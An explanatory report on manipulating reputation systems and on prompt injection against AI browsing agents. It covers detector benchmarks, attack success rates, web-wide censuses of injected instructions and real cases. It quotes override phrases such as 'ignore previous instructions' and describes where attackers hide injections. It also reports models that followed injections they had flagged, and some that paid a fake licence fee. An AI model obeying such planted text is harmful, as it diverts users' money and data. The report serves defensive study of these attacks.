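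If the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps 15% of the time, and the average page scores 1, a page with no incoming links scores 0.15 from the jumps alone. A spammer can create 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to the spammer's shop. Each page passes on 85% of its 0.15, which gives the shop a score of about 128. If the shop links only to those 1,000 pages, the surfer keeps returning and the shop's score rises to about 460, even though no outsider has linked to any of these pages.

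Adjusting the percentages would not remove the weakness. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links between members, not on who the members are. An attacker can therefore build a complete copy of the network out of fake identities, and the fake in the same position as the most respected real member must get the same score. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which states that no symmetric function can prevent an attacker from improving their rank, even if the attacker may add only one fake identity.

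The alternative is to measure trust from a chosen starting point. One method gives each link a limited capacity and scores each member by how much trust can flow to them from the start. Fake identities can pass trust among themselves, but they can't increase the amount that enters from outside. According to Loiseau, this means they can't raise the attacker's score, though they can still improve the attacker's rank. In that case, someone else's score must have fallen. PathRank, which uses the best single path from the starting point, prevents fake identities from improving either the attacker's score or rank. These results apply to a fixed network, so they don't cover an attacker who persuades honest members to add new links.

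TrustRank applies the same idea to web search. People vet a small set of good pages, and the surfer's random jumps lead only to those. The 1,000 farm pages would then start with a score of zero and have nothing to pass on until the spammer got a link from a vetted page or a page reachable from one. The same principle can limit votes. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a system in which bogus votes are very unlikely to outnumber the trust links between attackers and honest users. An attacker with 10,000 accounts and 12 such links would get about 12 votes.

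Scores then depend heavily on the members chosen as starting points. Hoffman and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over one of these members can do significant damage before anyone notices, so they recommend auditing them and never trusting them absolutely. Two agents whose users trust different sources could also reasonably give the same heat-pump blog different scores.

### Slander

A few false complaints can hurt an honest sender, because most honest senders receive very few real ones. A rival could push a shop that sends 5,000 messages a day to Google's complaint limit by signing up 15 accounts for the shop's newsletter and reporting every issue as spam. The accounts would cost $1.50 in total at Hearn's 2014 price. Gmail may well give little weight to reports from such accounts, but Hearn says Google saw competitors making false reports about each other in AdWords, its advertising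 service.

A system can make its scores less sensitive to complaints, but then a member who is cheating can carry on for longer. Hoffman and colleagues see no way around this trade-off, because a group that behaves well except when slandering one victim looks much like a group of honest members with a justified grievance. Requiring proof of a transaction helps, because attackers must then make a purchase for each false complaint.

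TrustGuard, a peer-to-peer system, compares each report with a member's own experience and with other reports, and discards those that don't fit. This works against small groups of liars, but it could also discard a report from the first buyer to discover that a heat pump gets noisy in its second winter. If liars outnumber honest reviewers, the system could discard the honest reports because they don't match the majority.

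Another defence is to give more weight to voters who have good reputations. RepuScore, the system that pools organisations' records of email senders, does this and ignores voters whose own score is below a threshold. Singaraju and Kang also allow each organisation only one vote, however many mail servers it runs. Attackers can exploit the weighting by slandering the people who complained about them, which reduces the weight of those complaints.

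### Whitewashing and the distrust of newcomers

Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper's account of a woman who joined an online eating-disorder group and won sympathy with invented stories. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another. In a second case, someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. The members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

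Friedman and Resnick proved that when new names are free, some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full record of every name. In each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

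If players can't change names, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. But a player who can change names can cheat and then come back as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

An arrangement that survives occasional mistakes is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, who cheat the newcomer just often enough that starting again under a new name isn't worthwhile. The average payoff per round is then

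1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95, so cheap names cost everyone about 5%. The theorem says that in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. It assumes that the public record is accurate, so it leaves out slander and false praise.

Newcomers sometimes have to accept worse terms until they build a reputation. New buyers on eBay might have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller shipped the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic*, the one without a reputation had to send their card first. Gmail similarly advises new senders to start with a low volume of email.

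An entry fee could replace the dues, but it has to deter rich cheats without excluding poor newcomers. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. Cheating brings one extra point, so a fee that deters a rich player has to be worth 100 points to a poor one. A tenth of the players leave each round, so a poor player expects to earn only about 10 points before leaving and would never join.

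Friedman and Resnick prefer a system that gives each person only one pseudonym per community. An intermediary would certify the pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. Members could stay anonymous and still have only one reputation to lose. The intermediary would still have to tell real people apart, so the system relies on the kind of authority that Douceur showed to be necessary.

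### Building a record in order to betray it

A good record deters cheating only while future business is worth more than the gain from cheating now. Loiseau uses the same game, repeated forever, with a discount factor δ for how much a player values the next round relative to the current one. Cheating gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, a total loss worth δ / (1 − δ) today, so a player has no reason to cheat if δ is at least 1/2. That threshold stays the same when 100 players share their records, but it rises to 0.995 if they remember only their own past partners, because a cheat rarely meets the same victim again.

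A seller has more reason to cheat when one deal is much larger than the rest. For a seller with δ = 0.95, a future of honest rounds is worth 19 points, so a single betrayal that gains 20 is more profitable. Several hundred honest sales of filters and brackets are therefore weak evidence that a seller will deliver a heat pump costing thousands of pounds.

For more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code to xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. This good record earned Jia Tan permission to publish the project's code, which the attacker then used to release a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating why logins had become slightly slow.

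The usual defence, as with email senders, is to give recent behaviour more weight. CORE, designed for wireless networks, instead gives older observations more weight so that a brief fault won't ruin an honest member, but this also protects a traitor who built up a good record before misbehaving. If scores fall fast, however, slanderers can quickly ruin an honest member's score, so Hoffman and colleagues caution that the defence also needs protection against false reports. P2PRep, a file-sharing system, adjusts the weight of old behaviour according to how well its scores have predicted new behaviour.

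Organised groups can adapt to scores that update quickly by taking turns cheating. In what Hoffman and colleagues call an oscillation attack, one team behaves honestly and props up the other team's scores while that team cheats. When the cheating team's scores fall too low to be useful, the teams swap roles. At any moment many of the colluders appear well behaved, and some may never deal with each other directly.

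A spammer can also make a domain look more established just by letting it age. Wong (2005), who headed the council behind SPF, included mock advice for spammers in a white paper on email authentication, such as buying a domain and leaving it mostly dormant so that it no longer looks new when it sends spam. Wong expected this to cost more than using a new domain at once, since spammers bought most of their domains with stolen credit cards and would need a registrar careless enough to leave them up.

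### Reputation hijacking

Using another site's good reputation is often quicker than building one. Hearn describes how spammers came to do this with links. When filters were blocking their shops' addresses, spammers bought random domains in bulk under the cheapest endings, such as .cc, until the reputation of those whole endings collapsed. When registrars began to crack down, spammers opened free blogs on blogspot.com and livejournal.com and used link shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one on the shortener's own domain.

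When many users publish on one host, a filter has no good way to decide what counts as the source. If it treats all of blogspot.com as one source, every spammer who opens a blog shares the reputation honest bloggers earned. If it treats each blog as a separate source, a spammer can get a new identity for free whenever the old one gets a bad reputation. The host is in a better position because it can delete the blog. Google and other large hosts connected their spam filters to their hosting systems to shut down pages automatically when their reputation fell. The earliest versions were too slow, and Hearn worked on a replacement that acted in real time.

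Spammers also broke into ordinary websites, but Hearn says this didn't work very well because few of those sites appeared in legitimate mail often enough to have a strong reputation. An agent that judged sites by age or search ranking would probably make hacked sites more valuable to attackers than Gmail's filter did.

From about mid-2010, some spammers turned to stealing email accounts and writing to the owners' contacts. The messages came from accounts with real histories, owned by people the recipients knew. Hearn led the Gmail team that spent about two and a half years bringing this under control. Wong had predicted the tactic in 2005, suggesting that infected computers should send spam under their owners' names and only to people in their address books.

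An attacker can acquire a reputable domain without stealing it. Wong's mock advice included finding a respected domain that had recently expired and sending mail under its name. Wong expected reputation services to watch for expirations and transfers and to reset a domain's score when it changed hands. This defence works only if the change is visible, and there may be nothing to detect when someone buys a whole company and the domain stays registered in the company's name.

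An attacker can take control of a subdomain even while the original owner keeps the parent domain. Suppose a manufacturer points support.example.com to an account at an outside hosting company, later cancels the account and forgets to remove the pointer. If the hosting company lets someone else claim the same account name, that person controls what visitors see at the manufacturer's address. The manufacturer can prevent this by removing old pointers, but an agent can't easily tell from the address that someone else controls the page.

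Established accounts can also be bought. A columnist in Maine's Press Herald put the price of a verified social media account from 2009 at about $900, and compared it to a deposit that the owner risks with every post. This is one columnist's figure, but it is thousands of times what Hearn's Russian shop charged for a new webmail account. The comparison with a deposit holds only while the owner keeps the account, because anyone who buys one to abuse it has decided that the abuse is worth more than $900.

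### What makes manipulation expensive

A false identity is profitable if it earns more than it cost before its reputation score falls. Suppose a spammer earns one cent per 100 messages and pays ten cents for a Gmail account, so the account must deliver 1,000 messages to break even. If Gmail stops it after 500, the spammer loses half the money. The spammer would also lose half if Gmail stopped the account after 1,000 messages but accounts were twice as expensive. Updating scores faster can therefore make up for cheap accounts, which is useful once SIM cards limit how far the price of an account can rise.

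Connecting reputation scores, as Gmail did for links and IP addresses, makes them even harder to manipulate, because a spammer has to change every feature at once. If a spammer has an independent 95% chance of changing each feature properly, the chance of changing them all properly is 86% with three features but only 36% with twenty.

This works best if spammers don't know which features count. Hearn says that Gmail kept many of them secret, and that moving the calculation to users' devices would show spammers exactly what to change. Developers of an agent that runs on its user's computer would face the same problem. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares the reliance on secret algorithms and other ad hoc protections to cryptography before it had a proper theory. He proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee that holds under very pessimistic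 assumptions.

Hearn also suggests letting senders use Bitcoin to prove that they have given up a sum of money, and attaching a reputation to that proof. Senders could stay anonymous but would have to pay again to start a new reputation. Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees applies here too, because a sum that deters a rich attacker may shut out a poor but honest sender.

An account would have to cost more to deter attacks on agents than to deter email spam. A spammer earns so little from each message that an account price of ten cents makes a difference. An attacker who diverts a single heat-pump order could take several thousand pounds, and would still profit after paying $900 for an account.

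## How far can an agent tell a hostile page by reading it?

An attacker who has bought or stolen a good reputation still has to put something hostile on the page. An agent's developers can look for it by searching for known phrases, training a small classifier, or asking a large language model to judge the page. They can also train the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions. A basic weakness of judging text by its wording showed up in spam filters about twenty years ago.

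### Padding with innocent words

In the early 2000s, many spam filters classified a message by its individual words. They compared how often each word appeared in spam and in good mail, then multiplied the ratios for all the words in the message. Suppose "mortgage" is 40 times as common in spam as in good mail, and the two kinds of mail are equally common. Based on that word alone, a message containing it is 40 times as likely to be spam as good mail. But if the spammer adds ten words like "Tuesday" that are each half as common in spam as in good mail, they divide the ratio by 1,024, and the filter rates the message as about 26 times as likely to be good mail as spam.

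In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) tested padding spam with words typical of legitimate email. By adding 150 words or fewer, they could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. The padding did little harm to the sales pitch because the recipient could skip it.

An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page often doesn't need to add harmless text to hide it, because the page already contains plenty. An instruction in one customer review sits among several thousand words written by the shop and its other customers, and may have little effect on a detector that assesses the page as a whole.

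### What each kind of detector sees

Searching for known phrases takes almost no compute, and the search can cover a page's source code, including text that the browser never displays. It catches an attacker who pastes "ignore your previous instructions" into a thousand pages, but misses the same command in different words or in French. It also wrongly flags a news article about prompt injection.

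A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of hostile and harmless text, so it can recognise hostile wording that isn't on a list. Meta's PromptGuard-2 has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, both tiny for a language model, and takes about a fifth of a second per page on an ordinary processor. Classifiers like this tend to miss attacks that don't resemble their training examples.

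A large general-purpose model can judge a page against a written policy without special training. It is more likely to detect that a polite paragraph about record-keeping is really a request for customer data. But it costs more and often takes longer, and the attacker can try to manipulate it too, because it reads the attacker's text.

Training the agent's own model to resist hostile instructions requires no separate detector and adds no delay. The model also has the user's task in its context, which a separate detector may not. But if the model fails to resist, the agent carries out the attacker's task and nothing alerts the user.

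### BrowseSafe

Many early tests of injection detectors used single lines of text, which are much easier to judge than a real web page. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test in *BrowseSafe*. They work at Purdue University and Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet.

The researchers started with 100,000 anonymised results that a browsing agent with millions of users had received from its tools. They took text from real sites, wrapped it in web code in eight styles, and added "distractors", harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and the invisible text that sites provide for screen readers. They then added attacks to about half of the pages. They put some attacks in hidden parts of the page and had a language model work others into visible passages in the page's own tone. The attacks in visible text often directed data to a domain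 that resembled the real one. The set had 14,719 pages, of which the researchers kept 3,680 for testing.

Their own detector is a mid-sized open model that they trained further on the other 11,039 pages. The table compares it with some of the others they tested.

| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Flags that were correct | Typical time per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 (86 million parameters) | 22% | 98% | 0.19 seconds |
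| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79% | 93% | about 2 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 80% | 94% | 23 seconds or more |
| BrowseSafe | 84% | 98% | under 1 second |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 87% of attacks, slightly more than BrowseSafe, but roughly a quarter of its flags were wrong. Sonnet 4.5 refused to give a verdict on 669 of the 3,680 pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. The share of correct flags would be much lower on the open web, where far fewer than half of all pages are hostile.

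Zhang and colleagues averaged the results of more than 20 detector configurations to find which attacks were hardest to detect. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hostile pages caught and the share of harmless pages passed, so random guessing scores 50%. Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest, at 76%, and attempts to extract the agent's instructions were the easiest, at 85%.

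The position of an attack mattered more than its type. Detectors scored about 91% on attacks in code comments and hidden form fields, but only 74 to 75% on attacks rewritten into a visible paragraph. They scored even lower on attacks in page footers and table cells, though the test contained only 15 footer attacks and 2 table-cell attacks. Detectors also scored higher on open commands (about 85%) than on attacks that avoided every obvious trigger word (about 75%).

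Distractors lowered the detectors' average score from about 90% on the 44 pages without any to about 81% on pages with three. The average changed little as the researchers added more. Many detectors had apparently learned to treat messy pages as suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained BrowseSafe several times, each time leaving out part of the data to test it on something new. They scored it by F1, which combines the table's first two measures and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. BrowseSafe scored 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, slightly above its usual 0.905. It scored 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack, the same as Sonnet 4.5 with no special training. When the attacks were in unfamiliar parts of the page, it scored 0.788, below the full-size GPT-5 at every reasoning setting.

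BrowseSafe's lead over the best general models therefore depended on its training on similar attacks. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the other models would match or beat it if trained on the same pages.

In use, BrowseSafe splits a long page into pieces and rejects the whole page if any piece looks hostile. This helps against padding, because harmless text in one piece can't dilute an attack in another. Checking each piece separately also adds false positives. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless page in ten pieces would have nearly a 10% chance of rejection. The researchers suggest sending only doubtful cases to a slower reasoning model, so that most pages would avoid the delay.

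### Detecting injections from live websites

BrowseSafe's attacks were artificial. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers University, includes injections that a working browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. These injections appear in 32,187 of the benchmark's 38,675 attacked pages. The researchers rewrote the rest of each page to protect people's privacy but left the injection unchanged. They also made a clean copy of every page, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.

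The newest large models caught most of these attacks but flagged some clean pages. When given the page's HTML, GPT-6 Astra missed fewer than 4% of attacks and flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Haiku 4.5 flagged two thirds of the clean pages, which would make it useless as a filter.

A detector with only 0.8 billion parameters, trained on pairs of attacked and clean pages, did better than any of the frontier models. In HTML, it missed about 2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. Its false-positive rate rose to 7.4% on the same pages in Markdown, a simplified text format that many agents read instead of HTML. The detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

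Although the full injection was still there in Markdown, detectors caught 14 to 16 percentage points fewer of several subtler types of attack, such as attempts to give the agent a new role. The drop was only 4 points for plain commands to ignore earlier instructions.

These results probably overstate how well all the detectors work, because the benchmark excluded attacks that its own selection checks missed. To be considered, a page had to trigger either the agent's own classifier or one of 25 phrase patterns. Three large models then each voted twice on whether the page contained a real injection, and the researchers kept pages with at least four of the six votes in favor.

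The selection process also provides rare data on a detector's false alarms in everyday use. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, but the vote confirmed only 58,036 injections among all candidates, including those found by phrase matching. Even allowing for duplicates, the vote confirmed at most about one in nine of the classifier's flags.

Chen and colleagues also ran fifteen of the models as agents on the attacked pages. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection as an attack when asked separately. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will resist the attacks it can recognise. Separately asking a model like Sonnet 5 to check the page first could prevent many hijackings, though it would also block many harmless pages.

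### How often injections work on current models

Laboratories measure how well the agent's own model resists attacks by counting how often the attacks succeed. Anthropic publishes these rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The table shows the September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1. Some tests added "probes", detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

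| Test | Attacker | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker tuned to these scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes) |
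| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | A stronger version with longer training, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% (probes) |

Many of the successful attacks were on older models. When a request triggers a safety classifier for cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5.1 passes it to an earlier Claude model, and the tests included these handovers. In the last coding test, every successful attack followed a handover, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The combined rate is more useful because a user of the product is exposed to both models.

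Training has made models much more resistant to attacks in the browser. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 4.8 but in only 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic considered the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software.

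No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but if they were a random sample, the true share of scenarios open to attack could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't show how well the system recognised a hostile page by reading it, because auto mode's second classifier checks the agent's actions too.

The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that compares models from different companies. The September edition used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public hacking competitions, and each attack was chosen because it had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. The Claude models ran without their injection probes, while the other companies' public services may have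 had extra protection. In the July edition, which had fewer scenarios and attacks, the figure was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. With reasoning on, Opus 5 had a rate of 0.56% in the July coding test. The rate was 2.68% in September, after Anthropic began counting requests passed to an older model. A stronger attacker raised it to 90.93%. Anthropic calls the test with the stronger attacker highly permissive, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Detectors also do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

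All these rates will soon be out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, less than two months after the September tests.

### Is an injection as hard to detect as a lie?

Early injections could be as simple as an instruction to AI agents added to a Wikipedia article, and models not trained against them often obeyed. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that as models learned to ignore such commands, attackers turned to the methods con artists use on people. Its example is the restructuring email that falsely claims authorisation.

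Recognizing that email as a fraud might require knowing that the meeting it mentions never took place, or that the "compliance" system belongs to an outsider. A filter given only the email can't check either. OpenAI therefore compares detecting such an attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It says that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks and that developers should also limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

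The BrowseSafe results support this only in part. Detectors did worse as attacks became better disguised, but they still averaged about 75% on the best-disguised wording, well above guessing. BrowseSafe's own detector scored 86% on attacks rewritten into visible paragraphs, so those passages must still have contained detectable signs of an attack.

The detector probably recognised the attack by the request itself. To hijack an agent, a page has to get it to do something, such as send an address to an outside system, and some trace of that request usually remains however politely the attacker words it. An injection is easier to detect than a lie in that the detector doesn't have to check whether the claimed authorisation is genuine, because an email from a stranger has no authority to grant it.

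But harmless pages contain requests too. A shop may use its returns page to ask customers to email their order number and home address, and an agent returning a heat pump should do that. The same sentence is an attack if the email address belongs to a thief. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for the large models include a similar case, a bland notice that customer-service updates go to an address at a lookalike domain. Recognising the attack requires knowing which domain the real company uses, which is a fact about the source, so content analysis alone can't settle the case. Giving the detector the user's request would also help, since a request for a home address makes sense during a return but not during a search for noise figures.

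Content analysis remains useful against crude attacks copied across many sites. Many injections now on the web seem to be of this kind. Chen and colleagues tried a sample of their mostly real injections unchanged on seven agents, and the injections achieved the attacker's goal on only 0.5 to 4% of tasks. Content analysis is also good at finding instructions hidden from human readers, but hidden text alone proves little, because honest sites use it for screen readers and security codes.

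Attacks on what an agent says are harder to stop than attacks on what it does. After revising their injections, attackers could change Sonnet 5's answer in 41% of the tasks where that was the goal, but they succeeded in only 8% of the tasks where the agent had to change something, such as a file or a setting. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%.

Those attacks still contained instructions, but a false statement can mislead an agent without any. BrowseSafe offers no evidence on false statements, since nearly all of its attacks try to extract data from the agent or do something similar. An honest page and a dishonest one can use the same words, as in Schlichtkrull's airline refund example. If a manufacturer understates a heat pump's noise level, the agent would need a measurement or another source to find out.

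## Does a website's reputation show whether its pages are safe for an agent?

Since content analysis misses some attacks, an agent's developers might want to score websites the way Gmail scored senders. A score would help only if sites that carry hostile text have different track records from other sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It counts injections across a large part of the public web and notes which sites carried them and who wrote them.

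### A census of injections

The researchers took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a full server name, so a company's shop and support pages may be on separate hosts under one domain. Running a trained detector on so many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", collected from earlier work and varied by swapping in synonyms. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, to find injections on servers that Common Crawl misses.

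A phrase search finds articles about injections as well as actual injections, so the researchers also checked the matches by hand. They grouped matches with the same wording, surroundings and position on the page, and two reviewers decided whether the text was an instruction to a model or only quoted or described one. They automatically accepted matches in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and a browser doesn't display, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

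Known injections were rare in the Common Crawl part, affecting about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. These figures are a lower limit, because the search missed text in images, most other languages and any attack that avoided the listed phrases. It also couldn't find pages that mislead an agent without giving it an instruction.

The wording of the injections was very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of cases. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Some of this repetition must come from the method, since a search for known phrases finds texts that share those phrases.

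A few operators also account for much of the total. Half of the 2,042 hosts carried the same template, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. Another five templates accounted for 4,274 injections on at most six hosts. Blocking those hosts would remove more than a quarter of the known injections, though a filter that searched for the templates could remove the same injections without blocking the hosts' other content.

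### What the injections ask for

Many of these injections have purposes other than attacking an agent's user. More than half are meant to make a model produce nonsense, such as printing the word "cabbage" five million times. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from AI companies, and about 3,100 are intended to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI that writes a job application to begin with "I AM A BOT". An injection can have more than one purpose.

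About 1,500 injections, on 139 hosts, promote a product, a person or the page itself, and only 13 are attempts to extract secrets. A reputation score that penalized a site for every injection would mostly penalize people who dislike AI scrapers, even though their pages may be good sources for someone choosing a heat pump.

The researchers tested how often the injections work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, giving each model every page in four formats. The table shows the results of these 5,200 runs by type of model.

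| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models, up to 8 billion parameters | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Five medium models | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Three large models, 70 billion parameters or more | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Two closed models, including GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The page's format also affected how often models followed injections. They followed 3.9% of injections in plain text, 1.1% in HTML or in a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% in the server's raw response. In HTML, a model can see that the page's author hid a sentence from human readers, whereas in plain text that sentence looks like any other. The rate for raw responses is low partly because about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, as the input was too long for the model.

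In six runs, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway. The rates apply only to summaries, so they don't show how often an agent with a payment tool would have spent money.

### Popular sites are safer, but only slightly more useful as a list

Khodayari and colleagues compared the affected domains with Tranco, which ranks domains by popularity. Injection rates were generally lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services were exceptions, with raised rates even at some higher ranks. Rates were comparatively low for banking and air travel.

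Popularity is therefore some evidence that a page is safe, but it is weaker evidence for shops, where an agent is likely to spend money. The comparison may also make popular sites look safer than they are, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or refuse crawlers. This leaves out most social media sites, which are very popular and full of text by strangers.

An allow-list based on popularity would work poorly even if popularity perfectly predicted safety. Suppose the list admitted one million of the 24.8 million hosts in the census and excluded all 285 on which Common Crawl showed an injection. It would still exclude about 83,500 hosts without a known injection for each host that had one. Blocking unknown email senders mostly stops spam when nine out of ten emails are spam, but injections are so rare on the web that blocking an unknown site almost always blocks a harmless page,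 such as the blog by someone who lived with the heat pump for two winters.

### Who writes the injections

For the Common Crawl part, the researchers also worked out who had put each injection on the page.

| Author | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content such as a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A visitor, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

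When each injection is counted separately, reputation looks promising as a signal, because a site's reputation reflects its operator's conduct and operators wrote four fifths of the injections. Operators who add injections also tend to use them widely, averaging 54 per host, so a rating service that finds one has good reason to suspect the site's other pages.

These injections also last long enough for a rating service to find them. Two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. However, more than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which an agent would not receive if it read only a page's text.

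The results are less encouraging when counted by host. Someone other than the operator wrote the injections on 106 of the 285 hosts (37%). Visitors left fewer than three per affected host on average, so a site's overall record would hardly change. These cases also matter more to an attacker who wants to exploit a site's good reputation, because anyone can post a comment on a respected site but only its operator can change its headers.

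### Later counts found more attempts at theft

In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of several editions of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, attempts to improve a business's standing with AI assistants, messages meant to keep AI away, and harmless guidance on how to summarise a page.

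The malicious group was small and crude but grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases from its own monitoring data in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another was designed to make them buy running shoes. A third advertised supposed military glasses and contained 24 attempts to make an AI advert checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an advert checker in actual use.

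Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while command injections of that general kind made up about 1% of the census. The two studies define their categories differently, and a security company's monitoring is likely to find more malicious sites than a general web archive would. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a typical agent will encounter these attacks.

Several of the attackers in these cases relied on other companies' reputations. The payment links led to PayPal and Stripe, which would pass almost any reputation check. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), from Zscaler, another security company, describes a fake documentation page for a Python programming library that told agents they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The attacker had filled the page with search terms to raise its search ranking and had set up ten repositories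 on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that linked to similar pages.

Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and tested 26 models on the fake documentation. Four of them paid. In a second test, the models had to identify genuine sites for DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. One model accepted a lookalike site when it was shown alongside other pages, and a different model accepted it when it was shown alone. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, none accepted the fake. But an agent that doesn't already know the real site's address needs a trustworthy place to look it up.

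Ordinary companies also try to influence agents. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one of these buttons gives the user's assistant a prompt meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These companies might have no record of phishing or malware. If an agent keeps its own notes on which sources to trust, such a prompt would let a company add itself to them.

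### The argument from SmartScreen

In *AI Injection Attacks*, published before any of these counts, SmartScreen engineer Eric Lawrence argued against relying on site reputation. Lawrence thinks SmartScreen should block known bad sites for agents as it does for people, but calls this "wildly insufficient" because new bad sites appear constantly and a blocklist is very unlikely to recognise one that hosts an injection.

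The census supports Lawrence's objection to allow-lists, that even good sites carry other people's text, since visitors had left injections on 81 hosts.

The objection to blocklists has weakened. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a separate list of sites that its Copilot assistant should not read, which it can update worldwide within hours. Some injection sites are also ordinary scams of the kind blocklists are already meant to catch. The DeBank lookalike could deceive a person as easily as an agent, and the fake Python documentation offered the same worthless licence to human programmers. Blocklists may therefore work fairly well against whole sites built to steal money, but they are much less useful against one planted review on an honest shop's website.

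### One address, many authors

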